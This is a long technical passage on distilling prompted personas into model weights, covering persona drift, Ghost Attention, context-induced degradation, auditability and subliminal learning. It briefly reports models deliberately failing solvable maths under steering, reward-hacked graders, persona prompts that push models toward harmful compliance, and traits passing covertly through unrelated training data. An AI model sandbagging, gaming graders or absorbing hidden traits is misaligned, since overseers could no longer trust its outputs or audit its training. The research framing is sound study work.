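Marlow might start to sound different after fifty messages about moving house, or when a company adds a system prompt for its own customers, even if nobody argues with him. A student can match its prompted teacher's answers on every test question and still behave differently from the teacher late in a long conversation, or when someone puts the persona prompt back or adds another one. The usual training loss does little to control these cases because developers mostly compute it on single questions with nothing else in the student's input.

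### How prompted personas fade

Persona drift is the gradual loss of a prompted character over a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the reply from 0 to 1, for instance by the probability a language detector gave that it was French.

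Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it could pick up only from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that models follow a system prompt less closely as a conversation goes on because of the attention mechanism, which divides a fixed total of weight among the earlier tokens whenever the model produces a new one. In the part of a smaller Llama model that they plotted, the system prompt's share of that weight stayed level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

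In a conversation between two chatbots, the effect of length is also hard to separate from the influence of a partner with a strong manner. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by using fixed user messages. They had seven models, all released in 2025, play eight fictional characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions after each cut.

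The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. The models' answers to a personality test became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no persona. By the last round, an automatic search found 41 percent fewer word patterns that distinguished the model with the persona from the model without it. Larger models faded less, but even the largest faded significantly. None of the dialogues came close to filling a model's context window.

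These dialogues were longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large public collection of chats, so the final scores exaggerate what most users would notice. But the characters faded faster when the assistant was giving ordinary help, which is what most people want from it.

### Whether a distilled persona fades too

A distilled model has no persona description at the top of its input that could lose influence. Bhargava and colleagues tested their trained models on the benchmark from Li and colleagues. They found that the personas stayed nearly constant through the dialogue, while those of the prompted versions weakened.

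Let $h$ be the conversation so far. The teacher gives answer $y$ to the next message $x$ with probability $p_0(y \mid C, h, x)$, and the prompt $C$ affects this probability less as $h$ grows. If a student matched the teacher's probabilities at every length of $h$, its persona would fade at the same rate as the teacher's. These students' personas didn't fade, most likely because the students were trained on single questions, with $h$ empty, so they learned how the teacher gives a first answer and kept answering that way.

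Suppose the prompted Marlow is plain-spoken in 95 percent of first answers and 60 percent of fiftieth answers, while the student is plain-spoken in 93 percent of both (invented figures). At the fiftieth answer, the student is 33 points above its teacher but only 2 points below the teacher's first-answer rate, which is what the developer wanted. A fidelity score for long conversations is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the teacher's first-answer score.

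Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, at the start of a dialogue, the models they tested followed general instructions less well and complied with harmful requests more often in character than out of it. In the interview dialogues, both differences shrank as the persona faded. A student that stays in character would presumably keep both drawbacks for the whole conversation.

A persona trained into the weights can still weaken over a long conversation. Xu and colleagues scored students' consistency with their character out of 100 and compared conversations of 10 and 60 turns. In the longer conversations, scores were 22 points lower for students trained with ordinary fine-tuning and 12 points lower for those trained with a reinforcement learning method. The researchers credit the smaller drop of their own on-policy method, reported earlier, to its long practice conversations, in which the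 student learned to recover from small slips. All the students kept a 100-token summary of the character in their input, so some of the decline may be due to the summary losing its influence. The comparison didn't include an untrained model prompted with the full profile, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned students stayed in character longer than a prompted model would have.

### Ghost Attention

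Meta had the same problem with Llama 2-Chat, whose early versions forgot an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Its solution, Ghost Attention, borrows from context distillation but leaves the instruction in the prompt. *Llama 2* describes the procedure:

1. Take a dialogue with several turns and attach an instruction $C$ to every user message.
2. Have the latest version of the model write the final reply $a_n$ with all those reminders in its input.
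3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, with the loss set to zero for everything before the final reply.

The last step is necessary because the assistant's earlier replies in the dialogue may not follow the instruction, and the model shouldn't learn to imitate them. With user messages $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and assistant replies $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the loss for one dialogue is

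$$-\log p_\theta(a_n \mid C, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_n)$$

In Snell and colleagues' terms, the teacher template has the instruction on every message, while the student template has it only on the first. Distillation trains the effect of repeating the instruction into the weights, so the model learns to behave as if it were reminded on every message, whatever the instruction is.

Meta built the training instructions from hobbies, languages and public figures, often combining them, and shortened half of the instructions to forms like "Figure: Napoleon". Meta reports that the trained model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, until the dialogue filled the context window. The model also followed an instruction to always answer in haiku, a kind of instruction absent from the training data.

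A developer who has one persona and worries about drift could use this instead of distilling the persona itself. The persona still takes up space in the prompt and disappears if someone leaves the prompt out, but an operator (a company that builds a product on the model) can replace Marlow with a different librarian by editing a paragraph.

The same method could make a distilled persona last through long conversations. A developer could generate such conversations with Marlow's description repeated before each answer, then remove every copy from the student's input. Even at the fiftieth message, the student would learn from a teacher that had the description immediately before its answer.

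### Putting the original prompt back

A distilled model can easily be given the persona prompt that was used to train it. An app may keep adding the prompt after the developer switches to the distilled weights, or an operator may paste it in to be safe. If the student has fully absorbed the prompt, one might expect adding it to change nothing.

Adding the persona prompt to the distilled model could also apply the prompt's effect twice. In the pirate example from earlier sections, the prompt raises the probability of "Ahoy" from 0.05 to 0.60, and a perfect student gives it 0.60 without the prompt. Adding the prompt would then apply its effect again if it multiplied the odds among the three greetings by the same factors as before.

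| | Ahoy | Hello | Hi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Original model with the prompt, or perfect student without it | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perfect student with the prompt, if the prompt no longer matters | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perfect student with the prompt, if it has its full effect again | 0.98 | 0.02 | <0.01 |

Bhargava and colleagues found a result similar to the one in the last row. When a model trained on an instruction was also given it in the prompt, it often followed the instruction considerably better than the original model did with the same prompt. Accuracy also improved on some benchmarks. Their Llama 3 model, trained on worked examples and then given them again in the prompt, scored 81.0 percent on the mathematics test GSM8K, compared with the 79.6 percent Meta had published for prompting with the examples alone. Accuracy on ASDiv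 rose by 0.7 points.

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues reported the opposite for on-policy distillation. They tested 14 combinations of task, teacher and student, covering system prompts for medical and safety questions, hints for two puzzle games, and general advice on mathematics. In 8 of the 14, restoring the prompt lowered the student's accuracy and made many correct answers wrong. They call this context-induced degradation and measure it with a harm rate, which is the share of the student's correct answers without the prompt that become wrong when it is restored.

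The table gives their results for system prompts, in percent.

| Task | Model | Original, with prompt | Student, no prompt | Student, with prompt | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Medical | Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 |
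| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 |
| Safety | Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 |

The clearest case is the smaller Llama on medical questions. With the prompt, it scored nearly 8 points lower after training than before, so training had damaged its ability to use the prompt being distilled.

The harm rates in the other rows overstate the net damage, because they count only the right answers that became wrong. For the larger Llama on safety questions, the prompt turned about 28 right answers wrong and about 22 wrong answers right, a net loss that could easily be chance. Any change to the input flips some answers. Even restoring the medical prompt for Qwen3-8B, which read only "You are a helpful assistant.", gave a harm rate of 3.7 percent.

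Harm rates were much higher in the games, reaching 41.2 percent in one configuration. These rates come from one randomly sampled attempt per game, so some wins would have become losses on a second attempt even without the prompt. But restoring the prompt also cut the share of games won by 11 to 18 percentage points in three of the four game configurations, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Context invariance

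Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. The student appears in the on-policy loss only as $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, its behaviour without the prompt. Training also changes its behaviour with the prompt, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x)$, because both depend on the same weights, but no term in the loss controls how. The forward-KL losses used by Anthropic and by Bhargava and colleagues don't control this either.

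They propose a second requirement, context invariance, which means that a distilled model should behave the same with or without the original prompt: $p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$.

The obvious way to achieve this is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the larger Llama, accuracy with the prompt fell sharply to about 66 percent by the tenth step, then gradually recovered. A teacher often has several good ways to answer, and the student can come close to the teacher both with and without the prompt while favouring different ways in each case.

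Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, compares the two versions of the student directly. It adds a term to the loss:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)] \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x)\big)\Big]$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which makes the training code treat the unprompted probabilities as a fixed target. The original loss still trains the unprompted student to copy the teacher, and the new term moves the prompted student's probabilities towards the unprompted student's. $\beta$ was 0.5 in most runs. The term reuses the answers that the student has already written, so it adds one pass through the model per step.

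Anchoring reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 configurations. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points, much of it from the games, and the average for the eight system-prompt configurations alone was 4.9 points. In the worst of these eight, the smaller Llama on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7 to 1.6 percent and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3 to 75.3 percent. Without the stop-gradient, the results were close to those of ordinary distillation. With the reverse KL in the new term, accuracy fell steadily after about 30 steps.

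The new term also limits how much restoring the prompt can change any behaviour. If the term's average divergence over whole answers is $D$, the probability of any particular behaviour changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average. With $D = 0.02$, restoring the prompt could make Marlow at most 10 percentage points more likely to flatter, on average.

Anchoring hurts performance when the student still needs the prompt. In one game, a small student trained without anchoring won 73.4 percent of the time with no hints in its input and 86.5 percent with the hints restored. When trained with anchoring, it won only 70.1 percent with the hints, because it had learned to behave as though they weren't there. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much the student has learned. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

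Bhargava and colleagues had already described another way to get this property, which they call Prompt Pursuit. The teacher is the current student with the prompt in its input, so the target moves further away as the student learns. The loss reaches zero only when adding the prompt changes nothing. Unlike anchoring, which weakens the prompt's effect until the prompted student matches the unprompted one, pursuit strengthens the unprompted student until adding the prompt has no further effect. On instruction-following tests, pursuit beat the original prompted model by 15 to 40 percent, so a developer who wants a moderate character risks getting a stronger one.

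### What could reconcile the two findings

The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Bhargava and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring the prompt | Often stronger or more accurate | Often less accurate |
| Training text | Teacher's answers | Student's own answers |
| Loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| Weights trained | LoRA adapter | All |
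| Length of training | Sometimes only five minutes | 90 to 100 steps |
| Prompts | Instructions, personas, worked examples | Task prompts, game hints, advice on mathematics |

The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. If a prompt is meant to produce sadness and the score measures sadness, applying the prompt twice raises the score. But a multiple-choice question has one right answer, and applying a prompt twice to make the model explain its reasoning or look for sarcasm may lead it away from that answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since Bhargava and colleagues also saw gains in mathematics. Those gains conflict only slightly with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that restoring the prompt changed accuracy by −0.1 and +1.0 points in the two mathematics configurations they tested.

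Some direct evidence suggests that the length of training matters. In the harmful cases, accuracy without the prompt kept rising during training while accuracy with it stalled or fell, so the gap widened. A short run with a small adapter might stop before the damage appears. In one game configuration, however, the harm rate peaked at about 70 percent after 20 to 30 steps and then fell sharply.

Training on the student's own text doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem. Xu and colleagues trained that way, with a mixture of both KL directions. Their students still scored about 16 percent higher with the full character profile than with the summary, as implied by the internalization ratio of 0.86 reported earlier. The profiles contained facts that the students had not fully learned. Restoring a prompt may therefore help until the student has learned what it contains, and interfere after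 that.

None of these studies changes one factor while holding the rest fixed, so the cause is still unclear. For a persona, exaggeration is the more likely failure, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect it. Answers to medical questions are also short, and Wang and colleagues suspect that small differences build up over the length of a reply. They found more harm in larger students, which wrote longer answers. A developer can check the effect of the old prompt by running the persona tests on the finished model with and without it.

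### Changing or replacing a distilled persona

An operator who dislikes the Marlow persona can delete the prompt that produces it, but if the persona has been distilled, the operator has to write a new prompt and rely on it to override the training.

A new prompt may not be enough to change a model's behavior. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reports that a model's default manner can override explicit instructions, even in well-written prompts. Its remedy is a setting, $\alpha$, that amplifies the system prompt's effect while the model runs, without retraining. With this setting, models can deliberately fail mathematics problems they are able to solve, write with a child's vocabulary, or refuse to help, all contrary to their training.

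An ordinary prompt seems able to change some traits of a distilled persona more than others. The test with opposing constitutions, described in the previous section, suggests that an operator could make a sarcastic model noticeably less sarcastic but could barely change how loving a loving model is.

Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that a distilled model can still respond to new prompts. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compares how much models' performance varies with the persona in the prompt. Performance varied much more in models trained by fine-tuning or distillation than in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This sensitivity is a drawback for reliable mathematics, but the less sensitive models tended to be less expressive in role-play. The distillation in that comparison did not instil a persona, so the result is only indirect evidence about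 Marlow.

Students trained by Bhargava and colleagues also kept much of their ability to use a new prompt. In the tests on other benchmarks described earlier, each student had one benchmark's worked examples distilled into its weights and another's in its input, and accuracy fell only slightly. This is easier than changing character, however, because the two sets of examples don't conflict.

Further training can even make a model easier to direct. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows successive versions of a social chat model that plays characters specified by users. In mildly adversarial test chats, the share of replies that broke the character instructions fell from 26.6 percent in the second version to 5.8 percent in the eighth, though it rose once in between. Annotators had labelled violations and rewritten some replies, so the model was trained directly on following such instructions.

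A distilled persona could get similar practice. If $s$ is a prompt that an operator might write, such as "Answer in two sentences, for children", the developer can include it in both templates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, s, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)\big)\Big]$$

The teacher's context contains Marlow's description and the operator's prompt, while the student's contains only the operator's prompt. The student then learns how a prompted Marlow adapts to an operator, including when he defers to the operator. Without such examples, the loss doesn't determine how the student behaves when the persona and the operator's prompt conflict.

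No-Context Anchoring could make this harder because it trains a student to ignore one particular prompt. If an operator reuses Marlow's old description with two lines changed, the student may ignore the changes as well. Wang and colleagues did not test edited prompts.

A persona that is easy to replace with a system prompt is also easy for an attacker to replace. *The Assistant Axis* sampled 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a question, in which the system prompt assigns a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who distils a character as a safeguard wants the model to keep that character under those prompts but still follow an instruction such as "be more formal". A single measure of how strongly the model holds to its persona can't distinguish resisting an attack from ignoring a style request, so a test needs both kinds of prompt.

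### Stopping training early

Later prompts can change a weaker persona more easily. Bhargava and colleagues call a model "half-baked" if training stopped before it matched the teacher. The sadness of their example model rose smoothly during training, so a developer can save versions at several points and choose one.

Bhargava and colleagues report that the half-trained model was moderately sad throughout. Mixing the outputs of the original and the prompted model in equal parts would instead produce cheerful answers half the time and miserable ones the other half. The average sentiment score would be similar in both cases, so telling them apart for another persona requires looking at the spread of scores across answers.

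Partial distillation suits traits that come in degrees. A developer may want a model to speak only somewhat more plainly, but a model that gives its name as Marlow half the time is unreliable, and so is one that keeps readers' loans private in half of its answers. Partial distillation may be even less suitable for facts, because partly trained models sometimes invented details related to the news they were learning.

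Early stopping also fixes the strength for every user, while the $\alpha$ setting from *Steer Model beyond Assistant* can change with each use of the model. An operator who controls how the model generates text could use $\alpha$ to strengthen a new prompt that a distilled persona would otherwise override.

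## What else changes, and whether the prompt's text reveals it

One argument for context distillation is that it is easier to audit than other training, because people can read the prompt, predict what the model will learn and object before the training starts. A developer who has distilled Marlow can show an auditor the paragraph that describes him, whereas a developer who used reinforcement learning can show only the weights, the scoring method and a very large collection of scored answers.

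The argument has three premises:

- The text describes how the prompted teacher behaves.
- The student learns that behaviour.
- The student learns nothing else.

A 2026 proposal called advice string distillation extends the argument beyond personas. An advice string is text, such as a system prompt or a cheat sheet, that helps a model with a task when included in the input. The developer searches for strings that raise the model's success rate, then trains their effect into the weights with on-policy distillation. The method is meant to replace reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, which can reward a model for fooling the grader. A language model could suggest changes to each string and keep the highest-scoring versions, but people would read the results and edit or reject them before any weights changed.

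The proposal's main example is a cheat sheet from a contest set by the mathematician Terence Tao, written to help a model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. It contains dozens of short rules, some of which require the answer "false" whenever certain variable counts occur. A reader can understand each rule without being able to tell whether it is right, or what else a model might do differently after learning it. The proposal also allows for thousands of strings, distilled one after another. Each later string would act on a model that earlier ones had changed, so it might not have the effect it would have had on the original model.

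### When the text misdescribes the teacher

Hu and colleagues' March 2026 study of expert personas tests whether a prompt's text predicts the teacher's behaviour. The personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, while a safety persona increased refusals of attacks. A reader could have predicted the refusals, but nothing in a description of an expert suggests worse answers. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gives the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona in its prompt, it counts the wrong outcomes, and its mark falls from 9 out of 10 to 1.5.

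The study also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of ten. Matching expert personas raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 0.60 in science and engineering and 0.40 in reasoning, and lowered them by 0.65 in coding. The coding scores have error margins of 0.58 and 1.0, so the drop in coding could be chance. The drop on MMLU was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.4 to 46.3 percent. Llama probably lost some of those points by not answering in the required format, since it scored 21.8 percent in the social sciences, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

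The persona's content hardly mattered in two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Any persona improved scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert persona did no better overall than a random one. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning habits these models had learned.

Their remedy is the gated LoRA adapter described earlier, which they train only on answers where the persona beat the unprompted model. They use the same comparisons to train the gate, a small classifier that reads the model's activations after the first layer. The gate switches the adapter on when it estimates at least a 50 percent chance that the persona will help. The adapter does not alter the first layer, so the gate receives the same activations whether the adapter is on or off.

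For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used the adapter on about 6 percent of MMLU questions and on 73 to 78 percent of the safety tests. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for fine-tuning without a gate. The average refusal rate rose from 60.3 to 63.7 percent, about half the gain from putting the matching persona in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate did not rise.

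Selecting examples this way protects the model's other abilities, but it makes the prompt a less complete record of the training, because what the student learns also depends on which answers won. An auditor would need the prompt, the list of winning answers, and a record of when the gate switches the adapter on.

### What a student cannot match

Even if the prompt's text describes the teacher accurately, the student may not learn the behaviour. For example, ordinary on-policy training never taught a model the name EdgeRunner AI, although the prompt stated it plainly. That problem could be fixed, but no amount of training can remove the mismatch that arises when the hidden prompt varies between examples and the student cannot tell which prompt the teacher received.

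Let $C$ be the hidden prompt, now chosen at random for each example, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the teacher's answer probabilities over the possible prompts:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[p_0(y \mid C, x)\big]$$

The log-ratio between teacher and student splits into two parts, one comparing the teacher with this average and one comparing the average with the student. Averaging over prompts and answers gives

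$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] = I(Y; C \mid X = x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term on the right, $I$, is the mutual information between the prompt and the answer $Y$, given the question. It measures how much an answer reveals about which prompt the teacher had. It does not depend on the student's weights, so training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when the student matches the average teacher. The smallest achievable average forward KL is therefore $I$. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove a token-by-token version of this result in *Self-Distilled RLVR*.

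Suppose a developer distils Marlow and a pirate into one student, choosing between the two prompts by coin toss for each question. Suppose also that the two characters never give the same answer. Any answer then has exactly half the probability under $\bar p$ that it has under the character who gives it, so the log-ratio is always $\ln 2$ and the floor is

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

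The best possible student answers half the time as Marlow and half the time as the pirate. Averaged over a 200-token answer, the floor is about 0.0035 nats per token, which could be mistaken for an excellent match. The floor is lower when the prompts produce overlapping answers. If the coin toss is between the pirate's prompt and no prompt, the greeting probabilities used earlier give a floor of 0.20 nats.

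On-policy training can make the mixture worse. The student writes its answer before the code pairs it with a prompt, so a teacher prompted as Marlow scores half of the answers that begin "Ahoy". With the forward KL, the ideal student mixes the two teachers' predictions at every token and might change character mid-sentence. With the reverse KL, no student has a finite loss in this extreme case, because every answer has zero probability under one of the two teachers.

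A single fixed persona prompt avoids the problem. If $C$ never changes, an answer cannot reveal anything about it, so the mutual information, and therefore the floor, is zero. Wang and colleagues note this about their own experiments, which used one prompt per task. The floor is also zero if the question determines the prompt, as when OpenAI chose the safety rules by the category of the request. Constitutional AI drew its principles at random, so its students could only learn a blend of them. A label in the student's input, like the task numbers in Snell and colleagues' experiment, removes the floor by identifying which prompt applies.

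When the floor is zero, an auditor could in principle learn the whole target of the training from the text of one prompt. With several unlabelled prompts, the target is a blend, and the auditor also needs to know how often the developer used each one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The student can learn more than the described behaviour, so the remaining premise does not fully hold. The benchmark losses reported earlier, such as those on Lambada in 2021 and on TruthfulQA after open character training, are small examples. More strangely, a student can also learn traits from text that never shows them.

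Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone, without the prompt, and the student came to prefer owls. This is context distillation with sampled text, on questions unrelated to the persona. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models, but in persona distillation they usually share one.

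Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models and several animals. Each teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discarded any output containing anything else. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, then asked it each of 50 questions 100 times, including what its favourite animal was.

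Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned a wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. Training a rank-32 LoRA adapter on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised this to 50.4 percent. The figure was 1.0 percent at rank 2 and 22.0 percent at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best rank varied by animal, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

The effect also depended on the rest of the input. The 50.4 percent came from a student that had Qwen's standard system prompt in both training and testing. When the researchers tested the same student without a system prompt, the figure fell to 12.9 percent. In their tests with cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect. Even a student trained with an empty system prompt can pick up a preference, because the formatting tokens around each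 message still appear in both training and testing.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may all be partly right. One, as Nief and colleagues describe it, is that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated numbers, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl". Another group traced the effect to the few digits at which the biased teacher's choice differs from the student's, and excluding those digits from the loss removed it. Nief and colleagues conclude that at some ranks a LoRA adapter learns the preference behind the numbers more easily than the numbers' own pattern. They call the effect fragile, but Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

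In these experiments, the prompt is a much better guide to what the student learns than the training data. An auditor could read all 10,000 sequences and find no sign of a preference that is written in the prompt. A developer who likes most of Marlow's description but not his scorn for romantic novels should therefore delete the line about it from the prompt, because deleting only the answers that express the scorn might leave some of it in the student.

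The prompt's text would not reveal a preference that comes from the teacher's weights. If a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model, prompts it as Marlow and uses it to train a fresh copy, the fresh copy could pick up some of the first copy's habits that are not in the prompt. This risk does not arise when the teacher is the student's own starting model, because the two already have the same habits.

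### Shorter answers and less checking

Lazaridis and colleagues point out that hidden text can change the length and style of a model's answers and its preference for certain words, as well as the behaviour the developer wants to change. These side effects matter most for models that reason at length before answering, because they rely on noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how a worked solution in the input changes a model's reasoning. On 100 hard mathematics problems, the model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens without the solution and 1,873 with it. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct long answers or 800 correct short ones, without giving it the solutions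 that the short answers depended on. Its accuracy on AIME24, a competition test, fell from 54.8 percent to 51.0 percent after training on the long answers and to 20.2 percent after training on the short ones.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found a similar but smaller loss with on-policy training. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions after training with different teachers.

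| Teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Larger model, no solution in its input | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with a worked solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, with a worked solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped until the researchers added the solution to its input, so on-policy training alone does not explain the loss. The last row shows a relative drop of 17 percent. All five reasoning models in the study lost between 0.8 and 6.4 points of accuracy when they learned from copies of themselves in this way. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

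The trained models lost accuracy mainly when they were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, they did about as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they did only as well or worse. The trained models also used fewer words that signal checking, backtracking or doubt, even after accounting for their shorter answers. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher with the solution in its input gives low probability to words such as "but" and "maybe", even in an attempt that ends with the right answer. They consider this a plausible but unproven cause of the lost accuracy.

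The smaller losses need caution. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of on-policy self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that AIME has only 30 questions, so one changed answer shifts the score by more than three points. Kaur and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 90 problems and repeated the training with three random seeds, finding a loss each time. This makes the overall pattern credible, but not the 0.8-point drop in a single model.

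The hidden text in these experiments was a correct solution, and an auditor would have found nothing wrong with it. A persona prompt contains no solutions, so it should not make checking unnecessary in the same way, but it could still discourage checking. For example, "You are decisive and never second-guess yourself" might well shorten a model's reasoning, and a careful reader of the prompt could see that danger in advance.

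Distillation does not always harm reasoning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions using a teacher with example answers in its input. Accuracy rose from 31.2 to 43.7 percent, and the average answer shortened only from 4,612 tokens to 4,180. Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples shortened the average answer to 3,273 tokens and lowered accuracy to 23.5 percent. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that the student's reasoning could grow longer during training when the teacher's input included the model's own reasoning, but shrank almost to nothing when that reasoning was left out.

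Kaur and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode during training and switched it back on for the test. Average accuracy was 59.0 percent, compared with 59.1 before training and 53.2 when reasoning was on throughout. A developer who wants to change how Marlow talks could try the same precaution, then test whether his manner appears in answers that follow long reasoning.

### References to instructions the student cannot see

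A student's output sometimes refers to text that only the teacher had. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their students' answers occasionally began with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a student's output states that "the reference solution says" no and begins to question its own calculation, although the input contains no solution. A distilled Marlow might similarly output that its instructions forbid flattery, which would confuse a user and reveal part of the prompt.

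Yang and colleagues found that such references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined. They attribute both trends to the mutual-information floor. Each problem had a different hidden solution, and they argue that once the student is close to the average teacher, the remaining updates mostly push it towards particular solutions it cannot see.

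A simpler explanation for the references is that a teacher with a solution in its input is more likely to mention "the reference solution" whatever the problem is, so the phrase is part of the average behaviour that the student is supposed to learn. Yang and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect references to a fixed persona prompt, because a fixed prompt has no floor. But if the student is just copying the teacher's phrases, it will refer to its instructions about as often as the teacher does. Llama 2's refusal that cited "programming rules", described earlier, came from a prompted teacher, and a student would have learned it in this way.

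The effect on accuracy is also unsettled. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, self-distillation with hidden solutions still finished at 52.5 percent, against 51.5 for the untrained model. *CEPO* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the same method scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

Unwanted references are easier to fix than lost reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues left the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss, which suppressed the opening phrases without lowering accuracy, though they call this a heuristic. A developer who trains on sampled text can also edit such references out beforehand. Maiya and colleagues used the prompt to tell their teacher not to comment on its traits.

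### The prompt as a hypothesis to test

Defenders of the readability argument can still claim that the prompt's text offers a good first hypothesis about what the training will do, even if it doesn't reveal everything. From Marlow's description, an auditor would expect plain speech, little flattery and more admissions of ignorance. The auditor can test for each of these, and for anything the wording might cause by accident, such as rudeness to someone who is grieving. Scored answers from reinforcement learning rarely suggest such a short list of things to test.

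Another advantage of context distillation is that an auditor can test the prompted teacher before any training, whether or not the prompt's text is accurate. If a mathematician's persona makes the teacher worse at probability, a few hundred questions could show this. Reinforcement learning offers no comparable preview of the finished model.

Testing the original model, the prompted teacher and the finished student on the same questions also helps locate the cause of a problem. If a change appears in both the teacher and the student, it probably comes from the prompt, while one that appears only in the student, like the lost accuracy on long mathematics problems, comes from the training.

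A developer can test whether the persona contributes to such a change by adapting a control that Robert and Qader recommend for mathematics, which compares the results with those from empty or random hidden text. The developer would distil an irrelevant prompt, such as a description of a garden, using the same questions and settings. If the resulting student also reasons less or writes shorter answers, then Marlow's description is not the cause, and rewriting it will not help.
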